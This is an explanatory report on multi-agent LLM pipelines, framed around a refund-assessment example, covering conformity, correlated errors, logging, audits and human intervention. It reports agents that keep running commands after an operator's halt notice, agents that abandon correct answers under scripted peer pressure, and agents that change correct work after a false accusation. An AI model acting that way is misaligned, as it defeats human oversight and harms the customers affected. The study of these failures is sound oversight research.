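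Agents often change their answers for reasons other than a good argument. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37% of answers changed when the researchers asked each agent to reconsider alone. Of the answers that stayed the same, agents switched 29.3% to another agent's answer when they saw the others' answers without the reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

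Before any discussion, the majority was right on 76.2% of all questions. This rose to 77.35% when the agents reconsidered alone, and to the same figure when they also saw one another's answers and reasons. The full discussion used 57% more tokens.

The result depended heavily on how many agents already had the right answer. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled which answers an agent saw from four others. When none of the four was right, the agent's accuracy was 5.6%. It rose to 14.0% with one right answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single agent that has read the letter correctly may therefore fail to persuade the rest.

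Discussion works best when the agents can check the disputed point. If they disagree about whether the word in the letter is "chair" or "chairs", they can reread it. Discussion is more likely to hide a problem when the answer depends on a choice the shop hasn't made. In the case of the late report, the two agents that approved the refund might give way to the three that refused it. The supervisor would then see five refusals and not learn that the rule about late reports is unclear.

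To avoid this, the orchestrator should save the agents' independent answers before they talk, so that the original split stays on record. It should also limit the number of rounds of discussion and escalate if the agents still disagree, since SCALE's results suggest that many disagreements will remain.

### When the agents agree

Agreement doesn't make a claim safe. If the intake agent writes that all four chairs broke, five assessment agents that see only this summary will probably all set the refund at $480. If they do, the vote entropy will be zero and SIGMA will skip every check.

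Models also make the same mistakes as each other when they have all the evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were all wrong on 9.1% of those. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to look more closely in this test, but checking only the pairs with disagreement would have missed the errors that all nine models shared.

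Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the total to 1.9 votes.

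Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even less reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers that a model gave to the same question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. RTDA uses the same 80% threshold for agreement, although its agents have different prompts. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so the error rate for refunds would probably be much lower.

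Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give one-third. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so an answer that only one model gives can be worth considering.

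Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why a change of developer makes so little difference. Suppose two agents wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two agents each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 1% of false claims. In one set of the researchers' measurements, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both agents would accept 4.2% or 3.3% of false claims, respectively. Keeping both agents in the same family but halving one agent's error rate would lower the share to 2.9%, if the correlation stayed at 0.36.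 A team choosing a second agent should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The orchestrator asks each agent about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. An agent that accepts both "exactly one chair broke" and "more than one chair broke" must be wrong about one of them. If two agents each accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses agents that accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that an agent is right.

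Agreement between models is more useful when they tend to make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement to choose among 12 candidate answers to reasoning questions. This method outperformed the other selection methods on every benchmark that still had room for improvement, which the paper attributes to the models' errors being less closely related. A team can estimate how closely its agents' errors are related by having the supervisor check a sample of claims, including ones on which all the agents agree.

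Agents may also agree because they defer to one another, as GPT-5.4 did when it abandoned correct answers after two invented peers disagreed with it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four open-weight models on questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Each model first answered correctly and then saw three scripted agents give the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the wrong answer 90% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 39%, Gemma-4-E4B 25% and Qwen3.5-4B 8%. A single scripted agent changed the answer in at most 10% of cases.

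The researchers then examined the models' internal activity for the fact behind the original answer, in this case Spain, which nobody had mentioned. In three of the models, they could still detect it after the model had switched to the wrong answer, though the signal was much stronger in one than in the other two. A model may therefore repeat the majority's answer while it still contains information that supports its original one, and the supervisor would see agreement with no sign of the conflict.

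Asking the agents to answer before they see one another's answers gives some protection, but they may also need to keep their own answers in view. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, the share of cases in which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%.

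## How disagreement is logged and learned from

Five agents split three to two over the customer who reported a broken chair 33 days after delivery. The supervisor's ruling will settle that refund, but it can help with later claims only if the orchestrator records more than the vote count.

### What the record contains

A record of that claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shared input | The customer's letter, the intake summary and the delivery record for claim 1207 |
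| Versions | Refund rules 7, prompt 3, and the name and version of each agent's model |
| Answers before discussion | Agents A, B and C refuse. Agents D and E approve $120. |
| Reasons before discussion | A, B and C: the report came three days late. D and E: the parcel spent a week at the wrong address. |
| Answers after discussion | All five refuse. |
| Prevailing answer | Refuse |
| Reason for review | The agents' first answers were split. |
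| Supervisor's ruling | Approve $120. The 30 days start when the parcel reaches the right address. |
| Later outcome | The customer returned the chair, and the warehouse confirmed the damage. |

Agents D and E switched to the other agents' answer during the discussion, so only the first answers show the disagreement. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports tests in which agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, some models corrected the mistake much less reliably than others.

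The log needs separate fields for the prevailing answer, the ruling and the outcome because all three can differ. Here the supervisor ruled against the majority, and the warehouse's inspection supported the supervisor. Outcomes are easier to get for some decisions than others. A customer whose claim the shop refuses may never send the chair back, so the shop will learn more about its wrong approvals than its wrong refusals.

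### What current tools capture

Existing logging tools cover only part of this record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 logging approaches from them on ten criteria. Most record individual calls to models and tools, with their inputs and results. They less consistently record messages between agents, agents' reasons and the permissions under which agents acted. A developer who wants the reasons should therefore have each agent write them down with its answer.

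None of the ten criteria covers a person's ruling or what happened after the run. The shop would probably have to add fields for both and link them to the log by claim number.

Some tools collect information through code inside the agent's software. They can record which agent acted and in what context, but they miss components without that code. Others intercept traffic at a boundary, such as the connection to a payment service, which covers more components but provides less information about the agent behind each request. Few approaches combine both.

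Wang and colleagues point out that later analysis can't faithfully restore information that wasn't logged. Some software reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the record should mark this as a guess. Logging everything isn't a good solution either, because customers' letters contain personal details. The researchers suggest withholding one type of record at a time from an analysis to find out which types it needs.

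### Why a disagreement is not yet a label

In machine learning, a label is the answer treated as correct for a training example. A disagreement identifies a case to review, but someone still has to find out who was right before the case can be labeled.

When agents disagree, the majority can be wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that three agents split two to one on 39.1% of questions from six benchmarks, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those cases. The researchers trained a classifier on records of the agents' debates to decide when to overturn the majority. It was right in 39 of its 48 reversals, but overall accuracy rose by only 1.71 percentage points out of a possible 10.0. When a language model judged the debates instead, accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

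The idea of using disagreement only to choose the question is much older than language models. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by committee*, proposed training several learners on the same examples and then asking about the case on which they disagree most. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* describes a simple version:

1. Take a new example that has no label.
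2. Pick two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far.
3. If they disagree, ask a teacher for the right answer. If they agree, skip the example.

The teacher's answer rules out every classifier that predicted something else, which is about half of the remaining classifiers if they were evenly divided. Under certain assumptions, this method needs exponentially fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

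The committee's disagreement also distinguishes errors that more labels could fix from errors due to chance. A classifier that has learned that a coin lands heads 55% of the time will always predict heads and be wrong on 45% of tosses. More labels can't improve it, and a committee of such classifiers would agree and so request none. Disagreement among LLM agents is a less reliable signal because their answers vary partly at random. They may split over a photo that is too blurred for anyone to judge, and the shop would learn very little from a ruling on it.

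### Experts rule on what the models dispute

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, applied this approach to transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. The task was to label each tutor remark with one of 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint, or with "none". A codebook defined the labels and gave examples. Two education experts had drafted it, then spent six months labeling remarks, discussing their differences and revising it.

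The researchers went back to the first version. Six models from six companies used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen, and vote entropy showed which remarks the models disputed most. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then revised the codebook. The experts contributed in three ways:

- *Editing.* GPT-5.6 Sol proposed revisions based on the disputed remarks, and the experts accepted, rejected or rewrote them.
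- *Answering questions.* GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six questions about each of 12 labels, for example how to tell it from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the disputed remarks.
- *Labeling with reasons.* The experts labeled 120 disputed remarks and explained each choice. They didn't see the models' answers.

The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks. They combined the models' labels in eight ways, compared each result with the labels the experts had agreed on, and averaged the accuracy.

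| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labeled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

The ranges cover different ways of using the same expert input. For example, answered questions helped most when GPT-5.6 Sol could also revise other labels the experts had mentioned.

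The disagreements were of almost no use without the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol could identify a boundary on which the models disagreed, but it had to guess which side the experts would choose. In an earlier test on 586 remarks, two automatic methods for improving prompts scored 48.7% and 51.2%, while the unrevised codebook scored 55.0%. Simulating the experts didn't help much either. The researchers had two GPT-4o agents debate 336 remarks on which the two experts had first disagreed, giving each agent one expert's label. The agents reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time.

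Labeling with reasons helped most on the labels the models had disagreed about most. It raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.295 to 0.568 on the ten most disputed labels and from 0.660 to 0.727 on the ten least disputed.

The comparison with the six-month codebook makes the quicker methods look better than they are. The experts had already finished the six months of work, so their three hours drew on what they had learned. They also labeled cases last, after practicing on the other two tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol may simply write instructions that other models follow more easily. Most importantly, no experts labeled randomly chosen remarks for comparison, so the study doesn't show that choosing disputed ones caused the improvement. It better supports asking experts to rule on real cases and explain their rulings than asking them to edit a model's draft, although it covers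 only one project and two experts.

The six models labeled the same remarks from the same transcripts in parallel, rather than as a pipeline in which one works on another's output. The method would suit five assessment agents that all read the customer's letter, but it would not find a mistake that all five had taken from the intake agent's summary.

The choice of agents also affects how much disagreement there is to learn from. When He and colleagues asked the same model to imitate different experts, agreement beyond chance between the labels was 0.68 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lower, at 0.48 to 0.64, when different models imitated the same expert.

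### Training on the majority view

A cheaper approach is to use the agents' majority answer as the label. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers then sorted the final responses by whether they matched the majority answer.

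Each majority response forms a preference pair with each minority response. If two copies answer 12 and one answers 15, there are two pairs, and in both the response that ends in 12 is the preferred one. In the training method called direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))])

where a is the majority response and b the minority response. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The constant β controls how strongly the model responds to the pair, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making a more likely relative to b. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

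Accuracy still rose. The table shows how often the majority answer after discussion was correct, both before and after DPO training, on competition mathematics (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K).

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 32.4% → 42.6% | 49.6% → 58.5% |
| Llama-3B | 37.8% → 51.9% | 65.6% → 71.7% |
| Phi-4B | 44.4% → 46.7% | 79.6% → 84.7% |
| Llama-8B | 32.8% → 59.7% | 74.0% → 81.9% |

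The models also improved when they worked alone. Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 22.9% to 46.0%. Training on the known correct answers gave similar results, so on these problems the majority answer was good enough to train on.

The three copies of Qwen-2B also agreed with each other more often, on 43.4% of GSM8K questions after training compared with 13.4% before. Part of this change has little to do with judgment, because responses could be only 256 tokens long and the share with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. But Samanta and colleagues found that accuracy also improved without the length limit. They warn that the method needs a model that is already fairly competent, and that it may amplify existing biases.

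The late refund shows how that could happen. If the shop uses the agents' first answers, three refusals and two approvals make six preference pairs, all of which train the model to refuse, even though the supervisor ruled the other way. After enough training of this kind, the next customer whose parcel went missing might get five refusals without anyone having chosen that policy.

The training can also disable the escalation signal. If a shop escalated every question on which Qwen-2B's three copies were not unanimous, the training would cut escalations from 86.6% of questions to 56.6%. Some of that drop would reflect better answers, but the votes would look the same if the copies had only learned to make the same mistakes. A shop that trains its agents to agree should check separately that the unanimous answers are right, or use agents without that training to decide what to escalate.

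Training can make use of disagreement without treating the majority answer as correct. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a mathematics problem eight times. In one version of the method, the model is then given two of its responses in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and asked to answer again. It earns a point if the new answer is correct and loses one if it is wrong, regardless of how many votes each side had. Query by committee also uses disagreement to choose training examples and gets the labels from another source.

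This requires an answer that software can check. A refund has no predefined correct answer, but the shop could use the supervisor's ruling or the warehouse's report instead.

### The claims nobody reviews

If the supervisor reviews only claims on which the agents disagree, the shop never learns how often its agents are wrong when they agree. This is selection bias, because the reviewed claims differ systematically from the rest.

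Suppose the agents split on 100 of 1,000 claims, and the majority is wrong on 30 of them. They agree on the other 900 and are wrong on 27. A supervisor who reviews only the disputed claims would find 30 errors and miss 27, almost half of the total. The record would show an error rate of 30%, when the true rate is 5.7%, and no errors among the unanimous claims. Any rules the shop wrote from it would address only the kinds of claim that agents dispute.

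Query by committee can skip cases where all the remaining classifiers agree if one of them is always right. Their shared answer must then be the true one, as *Activized Learning* (2011) explains, so asking for a label would add nothing. LLM agents don't meet this condition. Nothing guarantees that any of the shop's agents is always right, and their errors tend to coincide. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

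Researchers sometimes bias their own checks by reviewing only disagreements. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed up to 100 examples per dataset, all from cases where the original label and two models did not all agree. They therefore could not find mistakes that the label and both models shared.

### Random audits

The remedy is for a person to check a random sample of the claims on which the agents agreed. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) gives an example. Language models had reviewed the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in two rounds to find inconsistent materials. Experts settled 107 disagreements, which left 1,400 tasks with agreed labels. The researchers drew 90 of these at random within categories, taking proportionally more from the categories that the models had marked as inconsistent. Two people reviewed each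 sampled task without seeing the models' labels.

They changed two labels. The raw error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%, but that is too high for the whole set because the sample contained so many suspicious tasks. Both errors came from a category of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. The weighted estimate is therefore

(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%

or about 12 wrong labels. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, since a category can contain errors that the sample missed. They found none among 40 tasks that the models had passed as consistent, for example. If 7% of the labels in that category were wrong, a sample of 40 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

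The same arithmetic tells the shop how many claims to audit. If a share e of the agreed claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If 3% of claims are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 60% chance of including an error, and it takes a sample of 99 to reach 95%. At $5 a review, 99 audits cost $495, about as much as two and a half wrong payments at $200 each. The shop could audit a larger share of the expensive refunds, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group. The record therefore needs a field for the reason for review, so that people can later separate the random checks from the disputed claims.

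A trained detector could point the supervisor to some additional claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues built one that uses two models' internal activity to rank the claims they both accept. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar data, but only 64–66% of the time on new datasets. At that level, it can supplement a random sample but not replace it.

The sample also has to cover every kind of decision. The first audit in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) had a model review only the answers that a strict scoring rule had marked wrong. It could find right answers that the rule had rejected, but not wrong answers that the rule had accepted. A shop that audits only the refunds it paid would likewise miss the customers it wrongly refused. The researchers later had models review both accepted and rejected answers, and people then checked 174 items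 on which two judging models disagreed and 64 on which they agreed.

Cases without disagreement often pass such checks. *Claw-Eval* (2026) had people review 27 cases on which two automatic judging systems disagreed and 100 on which they agreed, and the reviewers confirmed most of the labels on which the systems agreed. This result is informative only if the reviewers could have found a mistake. In the case of the four chairs, the supervisor would need to read the customer's letter and set an amount before seeing the agents' answer. A supervisor who read only the intake summary would probably approve the $480 too.

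## What an intervention does to the task in progress

Suppose the supervisor reads the letter and sees that $480 is wrong. The intervention helps only if the payment agent stops, the amount is corrected, and the customer receives $120. The evidence on whether this happens comes from coding sessions, customer service chats and tests with simulated users, and nearly all of it concerns one agent at a time.

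### How often people step in

People rarely stop an agent while it is working. Even the experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's study did so in only about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Some interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake. In 7% of interruptions, the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

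The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so people often have little time to step in. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which gives a mistake in the longest turns more time to spread before anyone sees it.

Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built. People took part in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. People could probably repair most mistakes afterwards, since only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but the payment agent's main action is in that group.

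*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it didn't work. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's data. A language model sorted the messages, and developers who volunteer their logs may not be typical, but the gap between interruptions and later objections is probably too large for either to explain.

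A programmer loses little by waiting until the work is finished to object, because nothing happens to the code until the programmer decides to keep it. But someone supervising refunds who waits that long will be too late to stop a payment, unless the shop holds each one for a while.

Neither study shows whether stepping in improved the work. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code reached the version that users saved, but nobody knows what the share would have been without the users' corrections. They also read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. One of the most common problems was that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. The interruptions may have caused those failures, or the users may have given up on sessions that were already failing.

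### Taking over from an AI agent at Alibaba

A randomised experiment can separate cause from effect more reliably. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all the workers answered customers themselves. From August 15 to 31, 302 randomly chosen workers also supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 carried on as before. The researchers compared how each group's results changed.

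The agent handled only standardized requests, which Alibaba called AI-eligible and which made up 5.8% of the chats. The worker responsible for each of these chats could watch it and take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also pass the chat to the worker, one when the request went beyond what the agent could do and the other when the customer seemed frustrated.

The table shows the effect of giving workers the agent. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

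| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI-eligible | −15.5% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Other | −1.8% | No clear change | +0.09 |

Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read the estimates directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes. The tables here convert the estimates to actual percentage changes, so some durations differ from the published ones, including the 16.8% fall the paper gives for AI-eligible chats.

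Customers got faster service from the agent but liked it less. The agent may also have solved slightly fewer problems. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, repeat contacts in AI-eligible chats rose by 2.5 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, although the share was similar in both groups.

The other chats improved even though people handled all of them in both groups. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often, so they probably gave them more attention. Pay may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on these chats, while pay for AI-eligible chats apparently depended only on the number of chats.

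The experiment compared workers supervising an agent with workers alone. No group of customers dealt with an agent that nobody could interrupt, so the randomised results show the effect of the whole arrangement but not how much the interventions contributed.

### Technical and emotional escalations

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they had escalated and paired each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their pairs.

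| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation by the software | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation by the software | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (may be chance) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

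After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, though the chat took longer. Satisfaction was 0.86 points lower in chats that the agent finished alone. This difference is the best sign in the study that having a person take over helps, but the two groups of customers had different problems. About 73% of the chats without an escalation concerned payments, compared with 41% of the chats with a technical escalation.

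Emotional escalations came late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Technical escalations and takeovers that workers started themselves came much earlier. Workers also put less effort into the emotional cases, sending 8.9 messages on average after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other two groups. A language model scored those messages lower for seeking information, offering solutions and taking initiative, but not for empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats that looked beyond saving, and that they would have stayed engaged if they had stepped in earlier.

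That may be right, but which chats escalated, and when, was not random. The pairing accounted for what was known at the start, including the kind of problem and the tone of the first message. But a chat became an emotional escalation only because the customer later grew frustrated, and nobody can tell which customers in the other group would have reacted the same way to the agent. Easily frustrated customers might have given low ratings no matter who helped them. The difference in effort is also only about one message, and a worker who arrives late may have less left to do.

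Workers who took over a chat finished it themselves and never handed it back to the agent. The equivalent in the refund pipeline would be the supervisor setting the amount to $120 and sending the payment personally. This kind of intervention isn't a correction, because the agent never has to use what the person knows. The Alibaba results therefore can't show whether an agent would have done better with a worker's advice. Taking over also needs more of the supervisor's time than a one-line correction, which matters when other claims are waiting.

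### Whether a running agent stops

Alibaba's software transferred control of the chat, so the agent had no choice about stopping. A supervisor who only sends a message depends on the agent to obey it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with a routine server check, in which the agent had to look up the disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, then write a summary.

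After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the work and that it must run no more commands. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly what they needed to finish. The agents never mentioned the halt notice when it was in the output. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 trials but finished the job anyway, often reporting the halt at the end.

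When the notice appeared in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Munirathinam then tested six models on a simulated task. Gemini stopped in all 20 trials, but each of the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in five or fewer.

Ignoring a notice in a command's output can be sensible, because attackers sometimes hide instructions there. That doesn't explain why the two OpenAI models ignored the same notice when it appeared in the conversation. The remaining commands only read information and could do no damage, so these agents might behave differently if they were about to send a wrong payment. Most of the models are also old, and the newest ones may obey more often.

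Munirathinam found a reliable solution in taking the decision away from the agent. An added program read every tool result and ended the run as soon as it found the halt notice. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice before the agent could act again, and none of the 60 runs without one. Without the program, agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs and carried out 195 further actions in total. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design. The program would not affect a run outside its control.

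Keeping an agent from starting may be easier than stopping it halfway. When a notice at login asked automated agents to leave, GPT-4o left in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. The two situations differ in other ways, but the result is another reason to put the shop's main check before the payment agent starts.

### Whether the agent adapts to new instructions

Stopping the payment agent prevents the loss, but the assessment agent still has to work out the right amount. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt when instructions change during a task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, contains 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service.

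Each task came in three versions, all with the same correct final result:

- *Addition.* The first request leaves out a detail, and a later message supplies it.
- *Revision.* The first request contains a mistake, and a later message corrects it.
- *Retraction.* The first request includes an unnecessary condition, and a later message removes it.

The researchers first ran the agent without the later message and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. The websites kept any changes the agent had already made.

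The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended with the right result, first without the message and then with it. The percentages are calculated from Zou and colleagues' counts of successful and failed runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
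| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The case of the four chairs is a revision, since the assessment agent starts from a wrong fact and the supervisor corrects it. Such corrections made the largest difference for most of the models, but much of the increase comes from the design, because the researchers wrote the first request so that an agent would normally get the wrong result without the later message.

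The success rates with the message are more informative. Even the best model failed almost half of the tasks after it had received everything it needed. Some of those failures may have been due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption. Zou and colleagues didn't test the agents with the complete request from the start, so the results can't separate the two causes or show whether it is better to correct a running agent or to restart it with the right instructions.

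In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum. The agent did not fully replace the old starting point in the route form, so it reported times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated the routes before answering. The assessment agent could make a similar mistake by acknowledging that one chair broke while leaving $480 in the field that the payment agent reads, so the supervisor should check that field rather than the agent's reply.

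The extra work depended on the model and the kind of change. With an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 generated 8% more tokens than without the message, and Claude Haiku 4.5 generated 44% more, but the number of actions barely changed for any model. With a revision, Opus used 28% fewer tokens and about four fewer actions, perhaps because it no longer searched for something that wasn't there. For several models, additions caused the most extra work when the agent failed both with and without the message, so a correction can lengthen a run that would fail anyway as well as help one that could succeed.

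A message occasionally turned a success into a failure. This happened in one to five of the 165 tasks with additions, depending on the model, and in up to ten with retractions. Single runs vary by chance, so the message may not have caused all of these failures.

The timing of the message had no consistent effect on the success rates of the two strongest models, Opus and Sonnet. When the message came a fifth of the way through, each succeeded on 47% of the tasks. When it came four-fifths of the way through, Opus succeeded on 57% and Sonnet on 42%. The published timing results for the weaker models are not reliable because they contain duplicated rows.

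In another test, agents received three changes of different kinds, one at a time. Opus reached 42% after the third, less than with any single change. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% after the second to 20.6% after the third. A supervisor with several corrections might do better to stop the run and restate the whole claim, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

All the messages were correct, clear and necessary. Zhou's tests with people showed that real supervisors often leave out the key fact, so agents would probably adapt less well to real corrections. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

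### Errors the agent would have fixed itself

Some interventions are unnecessary because the agent would have corrected the mistake a moment later. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1,259 recorded runs on websites and in desktop programs. Two language models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors without help.

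Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the desktop recoveries took no more than two steps, and the median on the web was three. A few took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%.

If someone had stepped in immediately at every desktop error, more than half of the interventions would have been unnecessary. Waiting two or three steps would avoid many of these unnecessary interventions. But an agent that has fixed one error may still fail because of another. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those on which they fixed only some, and 20.6% of those on which they fixed none. Part of this difference is probably because agents are more likely both to fix their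 errors and to finish when the task is easy.

Duan and colleagues also built a program, ReCoF, to predict at the moment of an error whether the agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would not fix, depending on the model that made them. When it predicted that an error would last, it was right about 70% of the time. ReCoF did better than the existing methods they compared it with, but it would still leave a supervisor unaware of at least a quarter of the lasting errors.

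Duan and colleagues analysed recorded runs and did not intervene, so they can't say whether a person would have fixed the lasting errors or disrupted an agent that was about to recover. The small improvements in the live test of Meta's Wink give some support for intervening.

The recovery rates probably don't apply to the misread letter. An agent that types into the wrong field can see on the screen that nothing happened, but the intake agent gets no such sign when it writes "chairs" instead of "chair". Waiting is reasonable only when the next step is likely to reveal the error and nothing irreversible will happen first.

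### When the correction is wrong

A supervisor can also be mistaken. Suppose the pipeline has correctly set a refund at $120, but the supervisor confuses two customers and writes, "This refund is wrong, sort it out." The assessment agent could keep the amount, point to the letter and ask the supervisor what seems wrong. Or it could apologize and change the correct amount to a wrong one.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* using CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 computer tasks. In every run they counted, the work was correct before a false accusation arrived. The agent had either just finished the work or inherited it with a record of why it was right. The accusation was that the work had caused some later problem, but it did not include what to change.

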